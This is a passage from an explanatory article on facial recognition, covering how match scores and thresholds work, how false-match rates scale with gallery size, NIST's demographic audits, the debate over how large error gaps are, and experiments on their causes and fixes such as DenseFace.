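# Facial recognition research: its focus on demographic bias and the wider social effects of machine learning

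## How facial recognition works and how its errors are counted

Facial recognition is software that compares images of faces to decide who someone is, or whether two images show the same person. People use it to unlock phones and pass through airport gates. Police forces use it to identify people in camera recordings, and some shops and casinos use it to spot banned customers. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s, but it became accurate enough for use on this scale only in the 2010s. Studies of its harms have paid particular attention to demographic bias, which in this field usually means that a system makes more mistakes on some groups than on others. The number and kind of mistakes depend partly on the software and partly on choices its operator makes.

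### From a photograph to a score

A facial recognition system consists of a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator, according to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024).

The detector finds the face in the picture, then usually rotates it, centres it and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels. Pores and single hairs disappear at that size, even if the original came from a good phone camera. The feature extractor, a neural network made of many layers of arithmetic, then processes the square. The first layer weights and averages the pixels in many ways to produce smaller images that hold coarse patterns. Each later layer works on the output of the one before, and the results look less and less like a face. The network finally produces a list of numbers called a template or an embedding. The comparator takes two templates and returns a similarity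 score. A high score suggests that both faces belong to the same person.

Light, expression, head position and camera noise make every photograph of a person slightly different, so a system cannot look for an exact match as it would with a password. The hard part is producing templates that are close together for the same person and far apart for different people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how developers train a network to do this. The network typically contains tens of millions of adjustable numbers. The training program feeds in pairs of images and adjusts these numbers slightly, raising the score when both images show the same person and lowering it when they show different people. After enough repetitions, the network also produces usable templates for people who were not in the training images.

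In the 1960s Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues had people mark landmarks on each photograph by hand, and a computer compared 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth. That began to change in 2014, when researchers at Facebook trained a network on at least 800 photographs of each of 4,030 people. Over the next decade suppliers largely dropped their hand-designed measurements. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025) report in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* that in one government test, leading software searched photographs of 12.4 million people and failed to find the right person in only 0.13% of searches. That test matched visa photographs to pictures taken at the border, and the figure does not include the opposite mistake, finding the wrong person.

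### Verification, identification and facial analysis

Verification is a one-to-one comparison. A phone, for example, compares the face in front of it with its owner's template and unlocks if they match. Identification is a one-to-many search, in which the system compares a new image, called the probe, with a collection of images, called the gallery. A casino does this when it checks each arriving visitor against photographs of known cheats. A gallery of people someone is looking for, like the casino's, is called a watchlist.

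Facial analysis guesses a trait such as age, sex or emotion from a single face, as when a website estimates whether a visitor looks old enough to enter. People often call it facial recognition too, but the National Academies stress that recognition compares two images and uses entirely different methods. Confusing the two affects how people read the evidence on bias. The influential *Gender Shades* paper of 2018, for example, tested software that guesses a person's sex, so its error rates do not measure mistaken identity.

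### The threshold and the two kinds of error

Somebody has to choose a threshold for the similarity score, and the system reports a match whenever a score reaches it. The system can make two kinds of error. A false match, or false positive, occurs when it matches images of two different people. A missed match, or false negative, occurs when it fails to match two images of the same person.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of this software, gives an example in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). A search returns eight faces, and the top two score 3.142 and 2.998. With the threshold at 3.0, only the top face counts as a match. If the threshold is lowered to 2.9, the second face also counts, which is a false match if the top face was the right person. If it is raised to 3.2, no face counts as a match,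 so the search misses the right person. For any one system, moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other.

One error rate alone is not enough to judge a system. Software that cannot tell people apart can still have very few false matches if it rejects nearly every pair. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation models, uses this to test whether a model carries information about identity, by holding the false match rate at a low level and measuring how many true matches the model misses. A model with no such information misses close to 100% of them, while the best recognition systems miss under 1% at a false match rate of 0.01%.

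The conditions in which images are captured affect error rates as much as the threshold does. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best system in NIST's tests as of March 2026, set to make one false match in a million comparisons of mugshots, missed about one true match in 500. The leading mugshot system missed about one in 30 when faces captured at a kiosk were searched against a gallery of visa photographs, and surveillance footage is harder still.

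Thresholds also cause arguments because the scores have no common scale. Some developers use 0 to 1, others 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, and NIST warns against reading any of them as the probability of a match. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, it falsely matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, while its documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU replied that a product that was inaccurate at its default setting and came with little guidance was dangerous. Both points can be true, because the figure of 28 describes the software only at its default setting.

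Some searches use no threshold. Police investigators have traditionally had the system return a fixed number of the most similar faces, whatever their scores, for a human reviewer to check. If the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, the system still returns a full list, and every face on it is wrong. The false positive rate for such searches is 100% by design, and the reviewer is the only safeguard against a mistaken accusation.

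### Why large galleries multiply false matches

A one-to-one comparison gives one chance of a false match. A search of a gallery gives as many chances as there are people in it. Let f be the chance that a single comparison of two different people produces a false match. The chance that it does not is 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of N comparisons produces a false match is (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one is

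1 − (1 − f)^N

In *FRTE Demographics*, an ongoing set of results, NIST sets each system's threshold so that f is 0.00003 overall, or three false matches in 100,000 comparisons. The table applies the formula to a person who is not in the gallery, using this realistic value of f and one ten times higher.

| People in gallery (N) | f = 0.00003 | f = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 3% |
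| 1,000 | 3% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 95% | almost 100% |

An error rate that seems negligible on a phone gives a one-in-four chance of a false match in a search of 10,000 people. As long as this chance is small, it roughly equals the number of people searched multiplied by the false match rate for a single comparison, so searching ten times as many people makes a false match about ten times as likely. Operators of large galleries usually respond by raising the match threshold, which causes the system to miss more true matches.

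The number of false alarms also depends on the number of searches. In an example from NIST, a casino keeps a watchlist of 500 cheats and sets its system to allow only one false match per million comparisons. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false alarms. If two real cheats also walk in and the system catches both, five of the day's seven alarms are still false.

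When facial recognition is used for aircraft boarding, nearly everyone at the gate is in the gallery of booked passengers, so the common error is a missed match, and the traveller shows a paper boarding pass instead. Nearly everyone who passes a watchlist camera is absent from the gallery, and false matches harm bystanders.

The formula treats f as the same for every pair, but two people of the same sex and from the same region are far more likely to produce a false match than two people who differ in both. NIST measures its false match rates on similar pairs, so the table will tend to overstate the risk in a very diverse gallery. More seriously, NIST cautions that some search systems do not follow the formula at all. Some developers adjust each score based on the other scores in the gallery. Others index the templates so that a search never compares the probe with all of them. In some of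 these systems, the false positive rate stays roughly flat as the gallery grows. One-to-one results cannot predict their behaviour, so testers have to run actual searches.

### Two ways to measure an error gap

An error gap is the disparity between a system's error rates on two groups, measured as either a difference or a ratio. These two measures can change differently, even in opposite directions. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a system that errs on 2% of male faces and 4% of female faces, a difference of two percentage points and a ratio of 2. If a better version errs on 1% of male faces and 2% of female faces, the difference halves but the ratio is still 2.

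People who think the worry about bias is overblown tend to compare groups by the difference between their error rates rather than the ratio. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, pointed to a system that missed matches four times as often for people from Somalia as for people from El Salvador. The Somali rate was 0.63%, so the gap was under half a percentage point. This is a fair reply when the system is used to unlock a phone. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that a ratio of 2 would hardly matter if the error rates were one and two in a billion. But it objects that laboratory photographs are easy to match, and that a high ratio on them may persist on blurred camera footage, where errors are common and the difference is no longer small. Better systems also tend to be used more widely, which can raise the total number of errors even as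 the rate falls.

The gallery formula gives a further reason for caution, because a gap in false match rates that is trivial in verification can be very large in identification, even with the same software. ITIF's example doesn't cover this because it concerns missed matches. If the two columns of the table represent two groups of people, their false match rates in a single comparison differ by a factor of ten but by less than 0.03 percentage points. In a search of 10,000 people, the rates are 26% and 95%, so the ratio falls below four while the difference grows to 69 percentage points.

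The make-up of the gallery also changes the gap. NIST works through an invented case in which a false match between two women is 100 times as likely as one between two men, and women never match men. The gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. A search for a woman who is not in it has roughly a 20% chance of a false match, against 0.8% for a man. The ratio falls from 100 to 25 because the gallery holds fewer women than men. If the operator searches for 1,000 such women and 1,000 such men, about 200 of the women and 8 of the men will get a false match. Predicting harm from a published error gap therefore also requires knowing who is in the gallery and whom the operator searches for.

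The gap between groups also depends on which error is counted. A system normally applies one threshold to everyone, so if one group's scores run higher across the board, that group gets more false matches and fewer missed matches. In NIST's tests, the gaps in false matches are much larger than the gaps in missed matches.

Small differences between groups in the rate of rare errors are hard to measure. *Position* notes that Labeled Faces in the Wild, a long-popular set of test images, contains only 3,000 pairs of different people, so a system with a false match rate of 0.01% would on average make fewer than one false match on it. NIST uses more than a billion pairs, but its estimates for the narrowest demographic groups are still noisy, and the ratio of two such estimates is even noisier.

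### Errors, unequal errors and wider effects

Suppose a football stadium checks every face at the gate against a watchlist. If the system confuses a fan with a banned man and the stewards throw him out, that is harm from an error. If the system makes that mistake several times as often with women as with men, there is also harm from unequal errors. Greater overall accuracy may not end this second harm, because the ratio can stay the same. Now suppose the system recognises everyone correctly, and the club records who attended and with whom, then gives the record to the police or to advertisers. The consequences for privacy, behaviour, politics, prices or work are wider effects, and they can arise even when the system works exactly as its owner intended.

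The National Academies list concerns of all three kinds. The wider effects they describe include shops picking out wealthy customers for better treatment, cameras meant for safety being used to enforce minor rules against public housing tenants, and governments recording who attends protests. Sharper photographs and better software reduce errors, and setting the threshold for the worst-affected group can limit unequal false matches. These measures do not restrict the uses described above, and higher accuracy makes most of them easier. Research on bias often leaves such uses aside. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, calls mass surveillance a serious concern but places it outside the scope of its report.

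## Audits and benchmark tests of error gaps between groups

More than 30 years ago, researchers noticed that the accuracy of facial recognition varied with the race, sex and age of the person in the picture. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 2011 study found that Western algorithms performed better on Caucasian faces than on East Asian ones, while East Asian algorithms performed better on East Asian faces. The difference probably arose at least partly because each developer had trained its software mostly on local faces. If East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart, both sets of algorithms should have performed worse on them.

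Stewart Baker (2022), in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, quotes another early study, from 2012. The best commercial systems correctly matched about 94.5% of photographs for men, white people and the middle-aged, but only 89.5% for women, 88.7% for Black people and 91.7% for the young. These rates measure how often the systems found the right person, so they show missed matches but not false ones.

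### Gender Shades and the outside audits

Bias became a public controversy through a study of a different task, guessing a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that do this, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. They sorted faces by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin types, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard set of test images and 86.2% of another. A product can fail on a group that is scarce in the test images and still get a high overall score. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. If 90 of 100 test images come from group A and ten from group B, a system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B is still 90% accurate.

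Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled their own set of photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries, balanced by sex and skin type. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, at up to 34.7%, and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the worst result was closer to chance than to the products' performance on lighter-skinned men. Barocas and colleagues point out that the error rates were also higher for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall. A test that split the images only by sex or only by skin type would have understated the problem.

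None of this measures mistaken identity, but many news reports presented the figure of nearly 35% as a discovery about facial recognition, according to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. The association is right about this, although it represents companies that sell the technology.

A follow-up audit published by Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini in 2019 found that the three companies had acted on the gaps, as Barocas and colleagues recount. Microsoft had greatly reduced its errors on Black women by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists. So an outside test that names companies can lead them to fix a specific fault. It is less certain that the products also improved on faces unlike those in the test, because the companies now knew what kind of test to expect.

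In the ACLU's test of face recognition with Amazon's Rekognition, the software falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, and a disproportionate number of them were people of colour. Besides disputing the threshold, Amazon replied that the mugshot gallery might explain the disparity, since a gallery with many people of colour offers more chances of a false match to a politician of colour. The Federation of American Scientists takes the result as some indication that Rekognition made more false matches on people of colour, at least at the threshold the ACLU chose. Even that may overstate the evidence, because software with identical false match rates for every group could produce the same pattern if people of colour made up a large enough share of the gallery, and 28 false matches are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

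### What NIST found in 2019

NIST tested whether face recognition had error gaps between groups like those in *Gender Shades*. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US government collections of police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshot records included race. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the data to 24 countries with a history of relatively little long-distance immigration.

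Academic studies typically fixed the false match rate at the same level for each group and then compared missed matches. This in effect gives each group its own threshold and removes any gap in false matches from the results. Grother and colleagues instead applied one threshold to everybody, as real systems normally do, and found the largest gaps in false matches.

False match rates often differed between groups by factors of ten to more than 100, while missed match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On the immigration application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, much as the 2011 study would suggest. On US mugshots, false match rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for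 African Americans and Asians. Women had more false matches than men in every dataset, though this gap was smaller than the one by race. Children and the elderly also had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

The missed matches followed a different pattern. On mugshots, white and African American people had the lowest rates, and Asians and American Indians had higher ones. On border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had more missed matches, especially if they were older. The researchers attributed this to photography. Police take mugshots with a standardised set-up designed to produce good pictures of people of every race, while border cameras work quickly and in poor conditions. Whether the common claim that facial recognition works worse on Black faces is right therefore depends on which error one counts and how the photographs were taken.

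Some highly accurate search algorithms were an important exception, because Grother and colleagues could detect no gap in their false matches. The Security Industry Association counts six developers of such algorithms, including companies that were then supplying the FBI and US border control.

### The gaps in 2025 and 2026

NIST has continued its tests and last updated its one-to-one table on 5 March 2025. The Federation of American Scientists looked up the top-performing system in that table and compared women over 65 from West Africa with men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. The women's false match rate was 358 times the men's. The rates were about one in 50 comparisons for the women and one in 15,000 for the men. NIST sets the threshold to give roughly one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall, so an operator who relied on that figure would underestimate the false match rate among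 older West African women by a factor of more than 600. In a search of a gallery of 100 such women, a rate of one in 50 would give an 87% chance of a false match, compared with under 1% at one in 15,000.

Such a large ratio is not typical, because it compares the best and the worst of NIST's 50 narrow groups (five regions, five age bands and two sexes). The averages for the ten best systems are lower:

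| Groups compared | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans to Eastern Europeans | about 23 |
| Women to men | about 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20–35 | about 2.9 |

The product of the three averages is about 307, so the extreme figure is roughly what one would expect when all three gaps apply to the same person. Such large gaps are not limited to one product. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother (2026), lead author on the 2019 report, describes an algorithm from 2023 that falsely matched Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72 comparisons and Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000.

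NIST has also published newer results for searches of a photo gallery, and it updated its explanation of them in December 2025. It put border photographs of about 350,000 people in the gallery and searched it with more than 850,000 good, visa-like photographs. It set each system's threshold so that one in 500 searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery would give a false match, then counted false matches for seven other groups. In NIST's examples, searches for East Asian women gave about 200 times as many false matches as searches for Eastern European women, and searches for West African women gave about 19 times as many. One system kept every group's false match rate within three times the rate for Eastern European women.

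These numbers need correcting for the make-up of the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. NIST estimates the false match rate for a single comparison by dividing each group's rate by the number of people from that group in the gallery. This lowers the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and raises the West African ratio from 19 to about 50. Like the gallery formula, this correction can be misleading for systems that do not compare the probe with each person separately.

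### The case that the gaps are too small to matter

Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, thinks the worry about bias has become a moral panic. He blames the early gaps on poor lighting and too few minority faces in the training data, both of which developers and operators can correct. He cites a 2018 NIST test in which the best algorithms had error rates below 0.2% in good conditions. He also cites figures from US border control, where the error rate for women fell from 1.7% in 2017 to 0.2% in 2019, lower than the rate for men. The Security Industry Association and the think tank ITIF also stress how low the error rates are. The association notes that only four of 116 algorithms tested on US mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any race or sex. In one of its examples, the rate was ten times as high for Black women as for white men, but still only 0.1%.

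Overall accuracy has improved. The Federation of American Scientists reports that between 2020 and 2025 the error rate fell by a factor of three in NIST's verification test and by a factor of five in searches of mugshots. But these are rates of missed matches, which NIST measures after setting the threshold to allow a given rate of false matches. Better software misses fewer people at that setting, while the overall rate of false matches stays fixed. To get fewer false matches instead, an operator has to raise the threshold.

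Baker's own figures have the same limitation. He correctly argues that a group being "difficult to recognize" does not make it more likely to suffer false arrests, which is a good reason not to rely on the 2012 study. But this argument does not apply to false matches, and he does not discuss the large gaps in false matches that NIST had published more than two years before his essay.

The Federation of American Scientists examined eight companies that had made some of the 20 best systems and had each submitted at least four versions to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and the American company ROC had reduced their ratios by region, sex and age over time. SenseTime's had grown, and the other companies' results were mixed. With as few as four versions per company, a trend can easily arise by chance, so this is thin evidence about any one company. The results do suggest that better accuracy does not reliably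 bring smaller ratios. Some developers seem to have achieved both. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports a company announcement of near-identical false match rates across groups. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claimed first place in NIST's search of 12 million mugshots and a place in the "top tier" for fairness in false matches. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own results, but the test is public and competitors can check it.

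The argument from small numbers works better for some uses than others. The Security Industry Association points out that many galleries are small, such as the 250 passengers on a flight. In its own example, the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women and 0.01% for white men. At those rates, a Black woman who is not in a gallery of 250 Black women would have a 22% chance of a false match, compared with 2.5% for a white man who is not in a gallery of 250 white men. This hardly matters at a boarding gate, where nearly everyone is a passenger, but it would matter at the door of a shop with a watchlist of 250 people.

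The association's argument is stronger for police searches that use no threshold, and NIST agrees with it there. The gap in the algorithm's false match rate has no effect on these searches, and the result depends on the person who reviews the candidates. Baker considers this review an easy safeguard, since an officer can look at the two pictures. The Federation of American Scientists disagrees. Software tends to make mistakes on hard cases, which people also get wrong, and people are worse at recognising faces of other races than of their own. Adding a human judgement can make the result less accurate than the software alone. Grother rates software far above people at comparing strangers' faces, particularly when the people are tired, hurried or untrained, though he thinks people may be better at ruling out a match from some small feature. The association also wrote that US police had used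 the technology for over a decade without a known mistaken arrest, but by March 2026 there were at least nine.

### Doubts about the size of the ratios

Some of the measured gap may come from the test itself, because picking the highest and lowest of 50 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the difference between them. This casts more doubt on the figure of 358 than on the averages for the ten best systems, which pool many groups.

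Wrong labels can also distort the results. If a government file holds two photographs of one woman under different names, the test counts a correct match between them as false. If such mistakes are more common in some countries' files than in others, they would look like a demographic gap. This may have happened with Somalia. The Security Industry Association notes that one of the most accurate algorithms of 2019 had a false match rate of about 1% for Somalis and 0.07% for people from neighbouring Ethiopia, whose largest ethnic group it describes as closely related. A fourteenfold difference between neighbours is hard to explain by differences in their faces. Cameras and lighting may also vary from country to country.

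Labelling errors probably can't explain most of the gap. For them alone to produce a false match rate of one in 50, one in every 50 comparisons supposedly between different women would have to show the same woman twice. NIST also gives every system in a test the same photographs. An accurate system will match two photographs of one person however they are labelled, so labelling errors should raise the false match rate of every accurate system. Yet the gaps range from enormous to barely detectable, and some Chinese algorithms do well on the East Asian faces on which others do poorly. Differences that large must come mainly from the systems.

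The lowest estimate comes from Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company. He told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice the company finds a ratio of about 1.5 between racial groups. No published data supports this remark, and it's unclear which error or groups he meant. If he meant missed matches, or both errors together, NIST's results would not contradict him. The choice of groups could also explain part of the difference. NIST's recent tables compare people born in West Africa with people born in Eastern Europe, whereas an American company's customers mostly deal with Americans. In the Security Industry Association's mugshot example, the false match rate for Black men was 2.5 times that for white men, which is much closer to Klare's estimate than to 23. The larger ratio seems a poor guide to error gaps between Black and white men in an American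 city, though a better guide to those between travellers at an international border.

### What a test on good photographs can show

NIST's tests are well suited to comparing products. Its photographs are not public, so developers can't easily tune their software to them, and it has run the same measurements on many systems since 2019. The tables can show that one supplier's false match rates vary a hundredfold between groups while another's hardly vary, but they can't show that an installed system will behave the same way. Companies choose whether to take part, and some of the algorithms are prototypes that may never become products.

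Critics have objected that the photos in NIST's tests are too good. NIST accepts that its images do not cover every kind of defect, but answers that false matches can occur without bad photos. The large gaps it found between groups appear on clear, front-facing portraits. Poor photos could make these gaps larger or smaller depending on the algorithm, and nobody has fully worked out the effect. The Federation of American Scientists sees some evidence that gaps grow as the task gets harder.

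Bad images can raise the number of false matches. Grother shows that an image of only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a photograph of somebody else. As a face turns away from the camera, missed matches and false matches both become more common, so an operator can't solve the problem by moving the threshold. A threshold chosen using passport photographs may therefore admit many more false matches when the images come from a ceiling camera. Researchers don't have the large collection of surveillance images, with known identities and demographic labels, that they would need to measure how these errors differ between groups.

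Laboratory tests also leave out parts of the system. Barocas and colleagues observe that if every test image contains a face the software has already found, the test will not reveal that the detector misses some groups more than others. The test also leaves out the guard or officer who decides what to do about a match. They argue that most of the well-known tests are best treated as exploratory, because they are good at revealing a disparity but do not control lighting, pose and other factors well enough to establish its cause. Grother and colleagues advise anyone who runs a system to measure its errors on the images it will process.

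## Experiments on the causes of error gaps and on reducing them

To find out why an error gap arises, researchers have to change one thing, such as the training images or the camera, and hold the rest fixed. Such experiments have found several causes, and a cause of missed matches often does little to explain false matches.

### Unbalanced training images

The 2011 study of Western and East Asian algorithms pointed to training images as one cause of error gaps, as did *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the early research.

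In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) trained five copies of one network on BUPT-Balancedface, a widely used collection of about 1.2 million photographs of celebrities. It contains 7,000 people in each of four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They trained one copy on all four groups and each of the others on only three. They then tested every copy on 6,000 pairs of photographs from each group, half of them showing the same person twice.

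| Group | Accuracy with the group in the training images | Accuracy with the group left out |
|---|---|---|
| African | 92.9% | 80.3% |
| Asian | 93.3% | 84.0% |
| Caucasian | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Indian | 94.0% | 90.2% |

Accuracy on the groups that stayed in fell by less than one percentage point, so the large drops must come from the missing faces rather than the smaller amount of training. But the copy trained on all four groups was still most accurate on Caucasian faces. The copy trained without Caucasian faces had the most even accuracy of the five, mainly because it was worse at recognising them.

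Training on equal numbers of people from each racial group may not be the best way to get equal accuracy. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, drew 89 training sets from the same collection, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person, and varied the share of each group. A set with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each other group gave more even accuracy than a set with 25% of each. The most even result came from a set that was 75% Asian and 25% African. This is weak evidence for using that mix, because the best of 89 attempts probably owes something to luck and these small training sets gave an average accuracy of only about 75%. The experiment does show that balancing the number of people in each group is not enough to make accuracy equal.

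### What "balanced" collections leave unbalanced

BUPT-Balancedface is balanced only in the number of people from each racial group. It has about 47 photographs of each Caucasian person but 39 of each Indian person, and Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces tend to fill more of the picture. In *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, Wu and Bowyer (2023) found that the brightness of the dataset's faces ranges from nearly black to nearly white, and that nobody had controlled the angle of the head.

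The same problem affects test images. Wu and Bowyer showed that the number of people in a test hardly affects scores in one-to-one comparisons, which were much the same with 50 people per group as with 200. They then built a test set of front-facing, well-lit photographs and removed many wrong labels. Asian women had 53 times as many false matches as white men on an older "balanced" set drawn from the same source, but 16 times as many on the new set. For Black women, the ratio fell only from 36 to 30. Poor photographs and wrong labels may therefore account for much of the measured gap for Asian women but very little of it for Black women.

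### Lighting, cameras and face detectors

In 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security tested 11 commercial systems for photographing faces. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020), which uses data from the test, reports that 333 volunteers took part. Cook, Howard and colleagues ran the photographs from all 11 systems through a single matching program in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (2019).

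Sirotin (2021), one of the researchers, explains in a summary of the study that the matching program gave two photographs of the same person a higher score if the person had lighter skin. The size of this effect varied between capture systems. Since the matching program was always the same, the variation must come from how the systems took their pictures. Measured skin lightness also predicted the scores better than race did. These scores were for true matches, so they help to explain missed matches but are of little use for explaining false ones.

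Skin tone does not affect every system. Sirotin (2022) reports an effect in 85 of the 158 combinations of camera and matching program tested at such events. Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy* reports that at the 2021 event the median system identified 97% of people with lighter skin and 93% of people with darker skin, while the best systems identified more than 98% of every group.

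Facial recognition systems sometimes fail before they compare any faces. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025), 624 volunteers used two kiosks intended for travellers. The first kiosk failed to get a usable picture of two people, and the second failed with 44. The second kiosk used an old, free face detector from OpenCV, a popular software library. When the researchers ran this detector on the first kiosk's pictures, it missed 8.4% of the faces, while a newer detector missed none. The old detector missed 0.3% of faces in carefully posed portraits of the same volunteers, which may explain why earlier testing had not exposed the fault.

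The researchers estimated that on the kiosk pictures the old detector would miss 0.28% of people with the lightest skin in the sample and 24% of those with the darkest. The second figure is uncertain, with a standard error of eight percentage points, but replacing one component removed the gap without changing the matching program.

*UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian benchmark that uses self-declared race, also found that gaps between groups depend on the images. Accuracy was close to perfect for every group on the easy and medium images. On the hard images, accuracy fell for everyone but stayed highest for white people, ahead of Black and *parda* (mixed-race) people.

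### Hairstyle and face shape

In the 11-system trial, men's true matches scored higher than women's when the two photographs came from different days, but not when they came from the same day. This suggests that things that change between days, such as hair and make-up, contribute to the gap.

Long hair hides part of the face, so photographs of women tend to show less of the face. Wu and Bowyer removed this difference by keeping only pairs of photographs in which the visible areas of the two faces overlapped by more than 90%. The gap between men's and women's scores for true matches shrank by 24% on average. It shrank most for Asian faces and not at all for Indian ones. When the researchers also removed men with beards, the gap grew again, and for Black and Indian people it became larger than at the start. Beards may have been lowering men's scores and hiding part of the gap.

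For pairs of different people, matching the face areas narrowed the gap between the sexes for Black faces but widened it for white and Indian faces, where it had been small. Hair therefore explains some of women's extra missed matches but poorly explains their extra false matches.

### Balanced data, new training objectives and separate thresholds

The size of a training set can matter more than its demographic balance, even though balancing the data is the obvious way to reduce error gaps. In *DenseFace*, Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) compared published models on the test that Huber and colleagues used. One model, trained on an unbalanced set of about 12 million photographs, reached at least 98.5% accuracy on all four groups. It was more accurate than any of the models trained on BUPT-Balancedface, and its accuracy varied less between groups.

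Another approach is to change the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training pulls each template towards a central point for that person and away from other people's central points. But false matches come from the few strangers who look most alike. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) added a term that finds the ten most similar strangers from the same demographic group in each batch of training images and pushes their templates apart.

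They measured inequality in false match rates with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if every group has the same rate and 1 if one group has all the false matches. With the larger of their two networks, the coefficient fell from 0.88 to 0.64 on one test, from 0.64 to 0.34 on another and from 0.87 to 0.80 on a third, with no loss of accuracy. The improvements were slight with the smaller network. The first test is weak evidence because its Gini values move in steps of about 0.06, which is what the formula gives if each system made only 11 false matches in total. In that case, a single false match in a different group would be enough to move the result by one step.

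An operator can also leave the network unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group to equalize their false match rates. Linghu and colleagues object that this often requires knowing or guessing each person's group, and that it does not improve the software overall. Adjusting a threshold to reduce one type of error also increases the other. With the 12-million-photograph model, cutting false matches between Asian faces from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raises missed matches from 0.6% to 2.0%.

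### A repair in detail: DenseFace

DenseFace adjusts the score for each face without using a racial label. Three of the four researchers who developed it worked at the face recognition company VisionLabs at the time. The method is based on the observation that a network's templates are more crowded together for some groups than for others. Two strangers from a crowded group get a higher similarity score, so a single threshold produces more false matches in that group.

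The method first needs a reference collection. The researchers took 54,000 people, with equal numbers from each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and averaged each person's templates. When a new photograph arrives, the system finds the 128 reference templates closest to it and measures how tightly they cluster. If the average of these 128 templates has length r, and each template consists of d numbers (here 512), the density is

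κ = r(d − r²) / (1 − r²)

The closer r is to 1, the tighter the cluster and the higher the density. But because each template contains so many numbers, nearly all templates are almost at right angles to each other, and r barely varies. The method therefore subtracts 60 degrees from every angle between neighbours before calculating r, to make the differences visible. The final score combines the angle between the two new templates with their two densities. At the same angle, two faces from a crowded region get a lower score than two faces from a sparse one.

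The researchers set the threshold to give one false match per 1,000 comparisons of different Caucasian people and applied it to everyone. The table shows false matches per 1,000 comparisons within each group for CosFace and for AdaFace, the model trained on 12 million photographs.

| Group | CosFace before | CosFace after | AdaFace before | AdaFace after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
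| African | 8.82 | 0.91 | 6.66 | 1.71 |
| Asian | 7.69 | 0.43 | 4.77 | 1.19 |
| Indian | 5.96 | 0.62 | 5.44 | 1.36 |

This is a large improvement, and the network needs no retraining. With CosFace the method overcorrects, leaving Caucasians with more than twice the false match rate of Asians. The result depends heavily on the number of neighbours. For African faces with CosFace, the rate is 0.03 with ten neighbours and 4.89 with 1,024. The researchers judged 128 a good choice based on results on these same test images. On a second set of images, one model's rate for Asian faces fell only from 5.3 to 3.1. An operator would probably have to tune the method again for its own cameras.

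Within each group, DenseFace is barely better than the original model at separating true matches from false ones, so a group that gets fewer false matches at the common threshold will generally get more missed matches.

### When fairness measures disagree

Whether a repair has worked can depend on how one measures fairness. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, compared two measures that combine both kinds of error. One, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, uses differences between the highest and lowest group rates. The other, from NIST, uses ratios. If both errors get equal weight, the formulas are

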